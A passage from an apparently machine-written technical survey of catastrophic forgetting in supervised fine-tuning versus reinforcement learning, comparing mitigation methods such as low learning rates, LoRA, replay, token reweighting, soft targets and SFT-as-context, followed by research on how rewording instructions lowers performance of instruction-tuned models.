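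Gradient size is only part of the difference between the two cases above, although Diao and colleagues argue that confident conflicts do harm because they produce very large gradients. The upward push on the demonstrated token is 0.99 in both cases. The downward push falls almost entirely on one strongly favoured token in the first case and is spread thinly over 99 tokens in the second. This makes the overall gradient on the logits only about 40 percent larger in the confident case. Overturning a confident prediction may do more damage than choosing among many plausible tokens, but the masking test cannot establish this, because masking the confident conflicts also removes some of the largest gradients.

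The forgetting in this experiment was also narrow. Ordinary SFT lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on three general tests by 4.6 points, mostly because its score on a Chinese test of pronoun reference fell from 85.2 to 74.5. Its MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) supports the idea that training on correct labels can still do harm, using a theoretical analysis of a simple classifier in which several responses can express the same right answer. SFT teaches the model to prefer the demonstrator's version as well as to answer correctly, and learning this preference can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. RL that rewards every correct version equally avoids this shift, at least when the classifier starts with no preference among those versions and there is no sampling noise.

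### Selective updates as a rival explanation

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that RL forgets less because it effectively skips some examples. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes images and text, on seven question-answering tasks in a row. By the end, accuracy on a task had fallen from its peak by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. The SFT runs used a learning rate ten times higher, which may explain part of the gap.

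Removing the KL penalty or the chain of thought from GRPO hardly changed the average final accuracy, though training without the penalty became unstable and needed several restarts. Lai and colleagues therefore looked at how GRPO compares each response's reward with the group average. If all eight sampled responses are wrong, or all eight are right, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from that prompt. SFT still trains on both kinds of prompt, and makes large updates when the answer is unfamiliar. The researchers suggest that RL protects old abilities by concentrating on problems the model can sometimes solve.

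They also sketch a formula in which the expected harm from an RL update is roughly the harm from an SFT update multiplied by the variance of the rewards. If each reward is either 0 or 1, that variance peaks at a quarter, when half the responses are correct. The formula rests on simplifying assumptions, so it is better read as an intuition than as a measurement.

Both on-policy studies reject this explanation because simpler RL methods that lack GRPO's comparison between responses also caused little forgetting. This shows that the comparison isn't needed to limit forgetting, but selective updates could still be the reason, since a method that trains only on correct responses also learns nothing from a prompt the model always gets wrong. Self-SFT is stronger evidence against selective updates because it also excludes prompts for which the starting model found no correct response, yet it caused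 heavy forgetting.

### What the KL account leaves unexplained

The largest gap is the mechanism, since Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say why a large change on the new task disrupts old abilities. They did find that the disturbance spreads beyond the training task, because SFT changed how the model internally represented unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. On a measure where 1 means that the paragraphs keep the same relations to one another, an RL model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

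A model can lose an old skill only if its responses to old prompts change, whereas the KL in *RL's Razor* covers only new prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive a limit on forgetting from the change on old prompts:

$$|\text{change in old score}| \leq B\sqrt{\frac{H D}{2}}$$

$B$ is the range of possible scores, $H$ is the maximum response length in tokens, and $D$ is the average KL per token on the old task, with the old model as the first argument. For responses of up to 100 tokens scored from 0 to 1, a $D$ of 0.0002 nats limits the change in score to 0.1, while a $D$ of 0.02 allows any change. The KL on new prompts doesn't give such a limit, and it is a reliable substitute for $D$ only when the new task is close to the old ones.

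The same study tested RL on five recent image-and-text tasks, chosen partly because they were unfamiliar to the model. With GRPO, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 59.3 percent accuracy just after learning each task and 48.5 percent at the end of the sequence. With SFT, its average fell from 62.8 to 40.3 percent. The model lost about half as much accuracy with RL as with SFT, but it still clearly forgot, as Chen and colleagues' simulation had suggested it would on distant tasks. Adding a KL penalty on the new task reduced learning at all three model sizes without consistently improving final accuracy.

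The KL account also implies that keeping the model close to its starting point during SFT should reduce forgetting. In Diao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty reduced forgetting for only one of three models. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the maths score after training was 66.5 without the penalty and 53.6 with it, so the penalty clearly restrained the model. Yet the drop in general test scores was slightly larger with the penalty, at 3.9 points compared with 3.2.

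A small experiment with Qwen3-0.6B gives another reason to doubt that a single measure of distance from the starting model can fully explain forgetting. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) compared a model trained with aggressive SFT to a second model that learned from the SFT model's continuations of partial responses the second model had written. Both moved almost equally far from the starting model, but the SFT model kept 83 percent of its scores on two unrelated tests, while the second model kept 95 percent. This evidence is only indirect, because Nie measured distance by the words in the models' outputs, not by KL. A milder SFT run raised the maths score from 44.8 to 51.2 percent with almost no forgetting.

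It is also unclear how the account fits the recovery that Ren and colleagues saw during long SFT on maths, when scores in other subjects fell early and then rose above their starting values. If the model kept moving away from its starting point over those eight passes, the forgetting curve would predict that these scores would keep falling. Measuring KL throughout such a run would show whether the model moved back towards its starting point or moved further away without lowering the scores.

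## Training methods that preserve general abilities

Developers can reduce forgetting by changing how supervised fine-tuning updates a model, what text it trains on, or how they run the model afterwards. Most of these methods give up some of the new skill to protect old ones, so a useful test should measure both. It should also compare each method with ordinary supervised fine-tuning at a well-chosen learning rate, because lowering the rate is easy and often works well.

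### Smaller steps

Researchers were limiting step sizes to protect pretrained knowledge before today's assistants existed. According to *StatLLaMA* (2026), the early method ULMFiT used different learning rates for different layers and unfroze them gradually, starting from the top.

In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version, with one low learning rate for the whole model. They trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 medical calculations with worked solutions. They also tried LoRA and four other methods meant to reduce forgetting. L2 regularisation penalises changes to the model's weights, and Wise-FT averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. FLOW reduces the influence of some training examples, and TALR does the same for individual tokens. The table shows average scores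 in percent, where "general" covers instruction following, school maths and coding.

| Method | Medical, rate $10^{-6}$ | General, rate $10^{-6}$ | Medical, rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | General, rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| L2 regularisation | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Wise-FT | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
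| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

With ordinary SFT, raising the learning rate improved the medical calculation score by 2.4 points but lowered the general test score by 31 points. At the higher rate, none of the five methods preserved as much general ability as ordinary SFT did at the lower rate.

Lin and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the damage. Let $\Delta$ be the improvement in how well the model predicts the new data, and $\lambda$ the size of each step. Under their assumptions, predictions on old data get worse by at most

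$$k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so the formula does not promise that they will eliminate forgetting. Tokens to which the model gives a low probability contribute most to both constants. This could explain why, on a product-classification task, the higher rate did about as well as the lower one when the response was only a label.

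Chen and colleagues came to a less favourable conclusion. In their experiments a lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes over the data. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Lin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lower and higher rate | $10^{-6}$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ |
| Model size | 3 to 4 billion | Probably 1 to 1.5 billion, the sizes trained at $10^{-4}$ by default |
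| Tasks | Medical calculation, product classification | Instruction following, MMLU, Countdown |
| Training responses | Supplied with the dataset (MedCalc) | The starting model's own correct responses |

Chen and colleagues' lower learning rate is twice the rate that caused heavy forgetting in the medical experiments, so it did not fail because it was unusually low. One likely reason is that they trained too little at that rate. They compared two and ten passes, but ten passes at a tenth of the full rate move the weights only about half as far as two passes at the full rate. Another likely reason is that the model was trained on its own responses. It already gives these a high probability, so the SFT loss produces small gradients, and a low rate makes the updates even smaller.

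A third study supports the explanation based on data. In *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ on iGSM, a set of synthetic school maths problems with supplied solutions. The 1.5B model's score rose from 14.4 to 95.4 percent, so even a small model can learn a lot at a very low rate. But its average on general tests fell from 45.2 to 37.4, and the 7B model's fell from 67.4 to 59.2. A low rate is therefore a good place to start, but it doesn't always prevent forgetting.

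### Limiting which weights can change

The usual view is that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less, as the title of a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, puts it. Zhang and colleagues' experiments on translation and summarisation fit this view, since LoRA preserved most of the models' ability to learn from worked examples but gained less from additional data.

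The medical results appear to contradict it, because LoRA did badly on both the general and medical tests at the lower learning rate. Its general average was low mostly because of one model, Gemma3-4B, which scored 12.4 percent at both learning rates. That looks more like a fault in the setup than forgetting. At the higher rate, the two Qwen models averaged 66.2 percent on the general tests with LoRA and 43.8 percent with ordinary SFT. On medical calculations, they averaged only 20.5 percent with LoRA, compared with 56.2 percent with ordinary SFT.

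Even this comparison is unfair to LoRA, which usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues ran both at the same low rates, and LoRA's medical score was still rising as the rate increased, with almost no further loss of general ability. The experiment shows that undertrained LoRA learns little, but not how much a well-tuned LoRA model would forget after reaching the same medical score as full fine-tuning.

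Orthogonal subspace fine-tuning (OSFT) is a more targeted way to protect part of the model. Before training, it identifies the parts of the weights that matter most for existing skills, then updates only the rest. Red Hat, which offers the method in its software, suggests leaving about 30 percent trainable. When LLaMA-2-7B-Chat learned eight tasks in a row, its average accuracy on them was 48.4 percent with OSFT and 23.0 percent with standard fine-tuning.

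Red Hat says that changing the learning rate cannot fix forgetting, but Lin and colleagues' results at least partly contradict this. Red Hat's comparison uses a 2023 model and ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much OSFT would improve on SFT with a carefully chosen learning rate.

### Mixing in general examples

Replay mixes examples of old skills into the new training data. A small amount can be enough. Dong and colleagues prevented most of the forgetting with only 1/256 of the earlier data. But the replayed data has to cover the abilities at risk. When Thede and colleagues added general examples to legal data, they protected some abilities but not others.

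Developers who fine-tune somebody else's model usually don't have its original SFT data. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* describes a way to approximate it. The method first reconstructs the kinds of instructions the model was probably trained on. Several models then write responses, a filter removes poor ones, and the developer mixes the rest with the new domain data. The paper reports that this preserved general ability and improved performance on the new task, and that it worked better than mixing in public SFT datasets. The method requires extra generation and filtering, and the model may learn habits from the models that wrote the responses.

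The proportions of the mixture also matter. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that about half of the Tülu 3 data is maths. A model trained on that mixture predicted maths text best, but each extra maths example helped less than the one before, so a different mixture gave a lower average loss across domains. Lower loss is only indirect evidence of ability, since Kopiczko and colleagues found that held-out loss can rise while benchmark scores improve.

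*DomainPilot* (2026) fits a curve to the loss in each domain to find where the model is learning slowly, adjusts the data mixture, and tests the resulting models on benchmarks. Increasing the share of software data by 15 percent and of tool-use data by 25 percent raised a coding score from 23.2 to 27.0 and a tool-use score from 54.5 to 58.1. A general knowledge score rose by 2 percent even though the share of chat data fell by 8 percent. A model may therefore need less general data than its developers expect, although gains this small could partly reflect variation between training runs.

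### Training on the model's own responses

Another option is to keep the prompts and change the responses. In self-distillation, which Yang and colleagues described in 2024, the model rewrites each demonstrated response and is then trained on the rewritten version. This version keeps the information in the original but is closer to what the model would generate itself.

A model can also write its own training responses from scratch if the developer can check them. Chen and colleagues found that this limits forgetting only if the model writes new responses at the start of each pass. Two Qwen models trained this way, a method called Iterative-SFT, matched or beat ordinary SFT on instruction following and MMLU. They trained for as many rounds as it took to match ordinary SFT, so the method needs more computation for both generation and training.

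Responses saved from an RL run are another source of SFT data. Models that Chen and colleagues trained on them learned slightly less than the RL models and forgot only slightly more. This method still requires an RL run, but it lets a developer reuse the results.

On-policy methods can preserve much more general ability than SFT. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against GPT-4 on a conversation test fell from 41.6 percent to zero after SFT on a bigger model's Countdown solutions, but was 42.0 percent after RL on the same task. The main limit of on-policy methods is that the model must already produce a correct response some of the time, so they work less well for knowledge or skills it lacks entirely.

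### Giving some tokens less weight

If unfamiliar tokens do most of the damage, a developer can keep the outside demonstrations but make the model learn less from those tokens. TALR, which Lin and colleagues propose, multiplies the loss on each token by

$$w = \max\left(p^{1/\tau},\ 0.01\right)$$

where $p$ is the model's current probability for the demonstrated token. The constant $\tau$ is the median of the average losses of the responses in the current batch, so it falls as training progresses. For a response with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the average loss is 0.77. If $\tau$ has that value, the weights are 0.41, 0.16 and 0.75. The pushes on the demonstrated tokens shrink from 0.50, 0.75 and 0.20 to 0.20, 0.12 and 0.15, so the least familiar token goes from having the strongest push to having the weakest.

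The model can still learn hard tokens once they become more familiar. When the researchers fixed $\tau$ at 1, Qwen3-4B never scored above 21.7 percent on medical calculations, compared with 58.3 percent when $\tau$ was adjustable. At that fixed setting, TALR is almost the same as the alternative loss $1 - p$. Li and colleagues found that this loss helped a model that already knew a lot of maths but was harmful for unfamiliar puzzles. How much a developer should reduce the weight of hard tokens seems to depend on whether the model needs to learn what they contain.

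*Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) instead gives hard tokens more weight, because they can reveal gaps in the base model's knowledge. It uses this weighting to train a domain teacher, a model meant to be as good as possible in one area.

Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT) tries to separate tokens the model is unsure about from those that contradict a confident prediction. Diao and colleagues weight the loss on each token by the entropy of the model's 20 most likely tokens, divided by $\ln 20$ (about 3.0). If the 20 tokens are equally likely, the weight is 1 and the model learns as usual. If the model gives a probability of 0.99 to one token and 0.01 to the one in the training data, the weight is about 0.02.

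Three models were trained on 19,000 maths solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The table gives their maths scores after training and the change in their average score on three general tests.

| Model | Maths: SFT | Maths: TALR | Maths: EAFT | General: SFT | General: TALR | General: EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4 | 64.4 | 69.3 | −4.6 | −4.9 | −1.0 |
| GLM4-9B | 40.1 | 40.0 | 39.4 | −6.0 | −5.1 | −3.9 |
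| Qwen2.5-32B | 66.5 | 59.5 | 65.5 | −3.2 | −4.9 | −1.1 |

The 32B model is the best evidence for EAFT because its maths score started at 43.8 and it kept nearly all of the gain. Qwen3-4B started at 68.3, so it had little new skill to preserve.

TALR did poorly here, although it had reduced forgetting in the medical experiments. The two studies used different tasks and data, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Each method did best in the study that proposed it, and neither result is strong evidence of how the two would compare on a new task.

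EAFT adds little computation, but by design it gives almost no weight to demonstrations that correct the model's confident mistakes. Xue and colleagues listed confidence in a different answer as one reason some training examples remain unlearned, and EAFT would probably make those examples even harder to learn.

### Softer targets

Instead of changing the weight of a token, a developer can change the standard target, a probability of 1 for the demonstrated token. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoFT*, set a lower minimum, $\tau$, and choose the target closest to the starting model that meets it. (This $\tau$ is unrelated to the one in TALR.) If the starting model gives the demonstrated token a probability $p_0$ below $\tau$, the target is

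$$q = a\,\delta + (1 - a)\,\pi_0, \qquad a = \frac{\tau - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

Here $\delta$ puts all the probability on the demonstrated token, and $\pi_0$ is the starting model's distribution. With $\tau = 0.7$ and $p_0 = 0.1$, $a$ is two-thirds, so the demonstrated token's probability rises to 0.7 and every other token keeps a third of its original probability. If $p_0$ is already above $\tau$, the target is the starting model's distribution.

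For each domain, the developer chooses what share of the gap between the starting model and the standard target to close, and software finds the minimum that achieves this for each response. In the experiments, the share ranged from 15 to 80 percent.

Jing and colleagues trained two models on 36,000 reasoning examples and a third on 8,252 examples of tool use and other multi-step tasks. These are simple averages of the four in-domain and four out-of-domain scores for each model:

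| Model and data | In-domain: start | In-domain: SFT | In-domain: SoFT | Out-of-domain: start | Out-of-domain: SFT | Out-of-domain: SoFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reasoning | 46.0 | 48.5 | 49.4 | 79.0 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 57.5 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 86.4 | 82.5 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, multi-step tasks | 29.6 | 28.6 | 34.9 | 40.1 | 39.3 | 48.8 |

SoFT changed the models' predictions about a tenth as much as SFT did and also performed better, so the smaller change did not reduce learning overall. It did limit learning on TMax, a set of terminal tasks that the starting model could barely do. Qwen3-8B scored 7.3 percent on TMax before training, 16.0 percent after SFT and 9.3 percent after SoFT.

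The scoring may also have helped SoFT. A problem counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, which favors a method that keeps responses varied. The results could differ for users who get only one response.

Wang and colleagues' Anchored Learning also uses softer targets, but moves them as training progresses. It starts by training an ordinary SFT model and freezing it. A second copy of the starting model then trains towards a target between its own current predictions and those of the SFT model:

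$$q_t \propto p_t^{\,1-\alpha}\, p_{\mathrm{SFT}}^{\,\alpha}$$

After several passes, the method calculates a new target from the updated model and repeats the process. The default is five rounds with $\alpha = 0.5$.

On iGSM and MedCalc, the paper reports that standard SFT lowered general performance by over 53 percent, while Anchored Learning lowered it by under 5 percent. That SFT run used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and Anchored Learning's advantage is much smaller over SFT at $10^{-6}$. On iGSM, the 3B model solved about 93 percent of the new problems after either Anchored Learning or low-rate SFT, but its general average fell from 57.1 to 53.3 with Anchored Learning and to 49.6 with low-rate SFT. Across three model sizes, Anchored Learning avoided between a quarter and a half of the drop in general performance caused by low-rate SFT. It takes 1.5 to 2 times as much computing as standard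 SFT.

It is not clear why the method works. If the model matched each target exactly, after five rounds the starting model's weight in the formula would be only 1/32, and the trained model's predictions on the training text would be almost the same as the SFT model's. The benefit must therefore come from imperfect matching or from differences on other text, perhaps because training moved the model in smaller steps.

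### Combining the old and new models

Developers who have both the original model and the specialist can also try to recover old abilities after training by merging the two models' weights. Harmon and colleagues found merging unreliable, and in the medical experiments it lost much of the new skill. Wise-FT, a merging method, scored 40.1 percent on medical calculations and 64.4 on general tests at the higher learning rate, worse on both than ordinary SFT at the lower rate.

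Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, leave both the fine-tuned specialist and the original model unchanged. The specialist answers the user's question first. The original model then receives the question, this answer and an instruction to treat it as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final response.

The researchers tested this on 19 pairs of models: 8 for maths, 8 for coding and 3 for estimating nutrition from meal descriptions. The scores below are average percentages.

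| Test | Original model | Specialist | Original with specialist's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| IFEval, maths models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| IFEval, coding models | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Maths with formatting rules: correct answers | 40.6 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| Maths with formatting rules: rules followed | 50.1 | 21.3 | 45.8 |
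| Meals described in other languages: reply in the same language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

To summarise the results, they calculate a recovery rate, the share of the gap between the worse and the better model that the combination closes:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{combined}} - \min(s_{\text{original}}, s_{\text{specialist}})}{|s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{specialist}}|}$$

For AIME this is 42.5 out of 44.7 points, or 95 percent. The average was 92.0 percent for the specialists' gains and 94.2 percent for the abilities they had lost.

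The most informative tests require both kinds of ability at once. A simple program that sent maths to the specialist model and everything else to the original model could do well on the separate tests, but it could not solve a hard maths problem while following the formatting rules.

A second attempt alone does not explain the results. When the original model received its own answer on the nutrition task, its average error hardly changed, going from 35.3 to 36.6. When it received the specialist's answer instead, its error was 18.4. The specialist, given its own answer, correctly identified non-food questions only 17.9 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent for the combined method.

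The method depends on the original model being able to use the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often returned only the final result of a maths problem and ignored the formatting rules. A 32B model did this much less often. The final model can also be a different, stronger one. On English meal descriptions, Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average error of 17.4 and a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B had 16.5. When Gemini received the Qwen model's answers, its error fell to 14.1.

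The method needs no training or access to the original model's weights, so a developer can use it with existing specialist models. But it requires two models and two responses for every question, and the specialist itself still loses general abilities.

### What each method needs and gives up

Most of the controlled comparisons behind this table used models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, so the trade-offs may differ in larger models.

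| Method | What it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | Trial runs and tests of old abilities | Sometimes a little of the new skill |
| LoRA | Its own choice of learning rate | Some learning, especially with large datasets |
| OSFT | A choice of how much of the model to lock | Room for new learning |
| Replay | General data, or models to generate it | Computing spent on old skills |
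| Newly sampled responses | A way to check answers | Computing, and skills the model cannot yet attempt |
| TALR | A small change to the loss | Some learning from unfamiliar tokens |
| EAFT | A small change to the loss | Correction of confident mistakes |
| SoFT | The starting model's probabilities and validation data for each domain | Some learning on tasks the model can barely do |
| Anchored Learning | A finished SFT model | 1.5 to 2 times the computing of SFT |
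| Merging | The weights of both models | Often much of the new skill |
| SFT-as-context | Both models whenever someone asks a question | Speed, and the cost of a second response |

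## Why rewording an instruction can lower performance

One multiple-choice item states that deserts are extremely dry and offers four words to describe the liquids there: rainbow, plentiful, meager and talented. An instruction-tuned model chose "meager" when the prompt used an instruction from its training data to pick the correct option and answer with a letter. It chose "rainbow" when a new instruction described the item as a question for experts and told the model to examine the options carefully.

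Instruction tuning is supposed to let people describe a task in their own words, but tuned models can perform poorly when the wording is unfamiliar. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) tested models on instructions with wordings that were not in the models' training data.

### New wordings for familiar kinds of task

The team recruited 36 graduate students in natural language processing, who wrote 319 instructions for tasks in MMLU and BIG-bench Lite, a selection from a large collaborative benchmark. The main comparison lists 160, with 20 for MMLU as a whole and 10 for each of 14 other tasks. The familiar instructions, such as a request to pick one category from a list, came from each model's own training collection and were general enough to fit any task of the same type.

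The models were T0++ (a version of T0), two sizes of Alpaca, and two sizes of Flan-T5, which Google trained on its Flan collection. Each cell shows percent accuracy with familiar instructions, then with new ones. In multi-class tasks, the model sorts texts into several categories.

| Model | MMLU | Other question answering | Yes-or-no tasks | Multi-class tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
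| Flan-T5 3B | 48.1 → 47.5 | 59.0 → 56.0 | 66.5 → 61.1 | 55.6 → 52.1 | 57.3 → 54.2 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 53.2 → 52.7 | 67.9 → 64.6 | 65.6 → 63.6 | 58.7 → 55.9 | 61.4 → 59.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 41.9 → 39.7 | 48.6 → 45.3 | 53.8 → 52.4 | 32.1 → 16.4 | 44.1 → 38.5 |
| Alpaca 13B | 47.8 → 47.0 | 53.9 → 51.7 | 57.9 → 54.1 | 36.7 → 22.7 | 49.1 → 43.9 |
| T0++ 11B | 48.3 → 48.5 | 54.1 → 54.7 | 66.1 → 54.7 | 42.0 → 41.4 | 52.6 → 49.8 |

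All five models did worse overall with the new instructions, and the drop was statistically significant for every model except T0++. The average drop was 3.8 points. (The text of the paper gives larger figures, including 6.9 points for Flan-T5 11B, both in the preprint and in the version submitted to the ICLR 2024 conference. The table's figure of 2.2 points matches the scores for the separate task types.)

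A few tasks account for much of the loss. The overall score is a simple average of the other four columns, and the multi-class column covers only two tasks. On one of them, a fact-checking task called Vitamin C, Alpaca 7B fell from 51.4 to 18.1 percent. On the other, language identification, it rose slightly. Vitamin C therefore accounts for about 4 of the 5.6 points that Alpaca 7B lost overall. Random guessing among its three labels would score about 33 percent, so the new wordings seem to have pushed the model towards wrong labels. Most of T0++'s loss also comes from one task, on which it fell from 99.6 to 60.9 percent. Its 99.6 percent with the familiar wordings is unusual, since no other model passed 77 percent on that task.

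New instructions raised instruction sensitivity, the standard deviation across wordings, more consistently than they lowered accuracy. Sensitivity rose from 2.1 points with familiar instructions to 5.2 with new ones for Flan-T5 11B, and from 2.3 to 4.7 for Alpaca 7B. A user who writes a new instruction can therefore expect slightly lower accuracy on average and much less predictable results.

The performance gap between familiar and new wordings did not shrink with model size across Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. When Sun and colleagues trained Alpaca on the newer Llama 2 base model, the gap narrowed for some types of task and widened for others.

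They also found drops in text generation. When Flan-T5 3B summarised news articles, new instructions lowered its score on ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a reference summary, from 41.5 to 32.3. BERTScore, which compares texts by their internal representations in a language model, stayed at 95.3. The summaries may have changed more in phrasing than in content, although BERTScore varied little across the models and may be too coarse to detect a real loss.

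The study did not include base models, so it does not show whether instruction tuning made models more sensitive to wording. The familiar and new instructions also differed in ways other than familiarity. The familiar ones were general, while students wrote the new ones for particular tasks, and some of these may have been less clear.

### A wrong instruction from the training data

A second experiment separates familiarity from correctness. Sun and colleagues gave Flan-T5 11B six kinds of instruction on seven BIG-bench tasks.

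| Instruction | In the training data? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the most similar training task | Yes | 60.5% |
| From a different task with the same kind of answer | Yes | 57.4% |
| Written by the students | No | 56.8% |
| Written by the task's designer | No | 56.4% |
| Irrelevant nonsense | No | 39.3% |
| From the most similar training task, with "not" added | All but one word | 30.0% |

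Averaged over the seven tasks, models performed better with wrong instructions from the training data than with correct new ones. In the language identification task, for example, the wrong instruction told the model to name the category that four words belonged to. Sun and colleagues conclude that models may rely too heavily on having seen an instruction before.

The wrong instructions scored only 0.6 points higher than the students' correct new ones, less than the typical variation between wordings, and they scored higher on just four of the seven tasks. It is safer to say that they worked about as well. Even that is surprising, because they describe a different task. They also scored 18 points higher than nonsense, so they gave the model something useful, most likely the kind of answer required, which the wrong and right instructions shared.

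However, the model still responded to the meaning of its instructions. Adding "not" to a familiar instruction barely changes the text, but it halved the average score. On a task about combining concepts, accuracy fell from 78.0 to 11.2 percent, as expected if the model obeyed the instruction to avoid the right answer. On language identification, it fell only from 38.9 to 36.9 percent, so how much the model used the content of an instruction evidently depended on the task.

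### Learning the answer format

Instruction tuning may mainly teach a model to recognise what form an answer should take. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this by removing or corrupting parts of the instructions during training, using a T5 model with 770 million parameters and the tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions.

In one experiment, the task definitions were cut down to a list of permitted labels, or removed entirely for tasks without fixed labels. The resulting model did almost as well on unseen tasks as one trained on the full definitions. In another, the definitions were kept, but the model was trained with misleading examples that had the right format and the wrong answer. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task, and only a slight one with 200.

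These results are weaker evidence against instruction tuning than they seem, because in each experiment the model could still infer the task from another part of the prompt. Prompts with shortened definitions still included two correct worked examples, and prompts with misleading examples still included the full definition.

Comparing the model with random guessing gives more direct evidence. Before instruction tuning, the model produced a permitted label for 27 percent of classification questions and the right one for 12.8 percent. Training on a single example per task raised these figures to 97 and 43 percent. Choosing a permitted label at random would have scored 42.6 percent, so nearly all of the early gain could come from learning the format. With 200 examples per task the score reached 52 percent, so the model eventually learned more than the format.

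Format errors also lowered T0's score. In Kung and Peng's tests, T0 gave a permitted label only 65 percent of the time, and restricting its output to the permitted labels raised its score from 34.0 to 51.3 percent.

Answers in an unexpected form cannot explain the drops that Sun and colleagues measured, because the researchers compared only the probabilities a model gave to the permitted answers and took the highest. If familiar instructions act as cues, they must affect which permitted answer the model rates most probable, perhaps by indicating the type of task.

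The format account also fits some models better than others. When Kung and Peng tested Alpaca 7B without further training, removing the task definitions lowered its score from 44.4 to 34.8 on generative tasks and from 45.1 to 41.7 on classification. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 varied instructions instead of a few hundred fixed task definitions, which may be why it depended more on the instruction's content. None of the models in the study had more than 7 billion parameters.

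### Distance from familiar wordings

A new wording might also fail because the model represents it differently from the wordings it trained on. A language model turns a prompt into lists of numbers, called representations, and similar lists tend to lead to similar outputs. Sun and colleagues took representations from the second-to-last layer of Flan-T5 11B, just before it produced its first token, and measured the distance from each new instruction to the nearest familiar one.

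| Tasks | Average distance | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 19.8 | 0.5 |
| Yes-or-no tasks | 25.3 | 2.0 |
| Multi-class tasks | 26.1 | 2.8 |
| Other question answering | 37.9 | 3.4 |

The order fits the explanation, but there are only four points. In a finer-grained analysis, greater distance still went with larger drops, but the relationship was weak and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

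We also can't tell from distance alone what the representations capture. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) compared the influence of a prompt's form with that of its content. They used RL instead of SFT to train models of 78 million to 1.3 billion parameters on tasks in text-based environments. Four templates gave the model the same information about its goal, possible actions and surroundings. One used line breaks, another changed the order, a third used tags like those on a web page, and the fourth used ordinary prose.

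Training on one template raised the two smaller models' success rate on household tasks from at most 45 percent to above 90 percent. Switching to another template then lowered success by roughly 30 percent in the worst cases. The researchers compared the models' representations of the prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. Different situations in the same template had a similarity above 0.99, while the same situation in different templates had a similarity of only 0.38 to 0.55.

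The models grouped prompts by template much more than by content. This could be because prompts in one template share most of their words. But the templates also differ in order and layout, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of wording from the effects of those differences.

The similarities were nearly the same before training, so training did not create the grouping. The grouping was also not enough to cause failure, since models trained on all four templates performed much more evenly across them even though their representations remained just as separate. A model can apparently learn the right response to each group of prompts without merging the groups. The separation may matter more for a template the model has never seen, because it has no learned response to that template. Consistent with this, extra training that pulled the groups together improved success on a fifth, unfamiliar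 template.

### Knowing a synonym and failing to act on it

*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song et al., 2026) reports evidence against another possible explanation for failures on new wordings, that fine-tuning makes a model forget what some words mean. The researchers studied small models trained with RL to do simulated household chores. The original instructions followed fixed templates, such as "put a book in sidetable". The researchers reworded them in 29 ways, changing the description of the action, the object or both.

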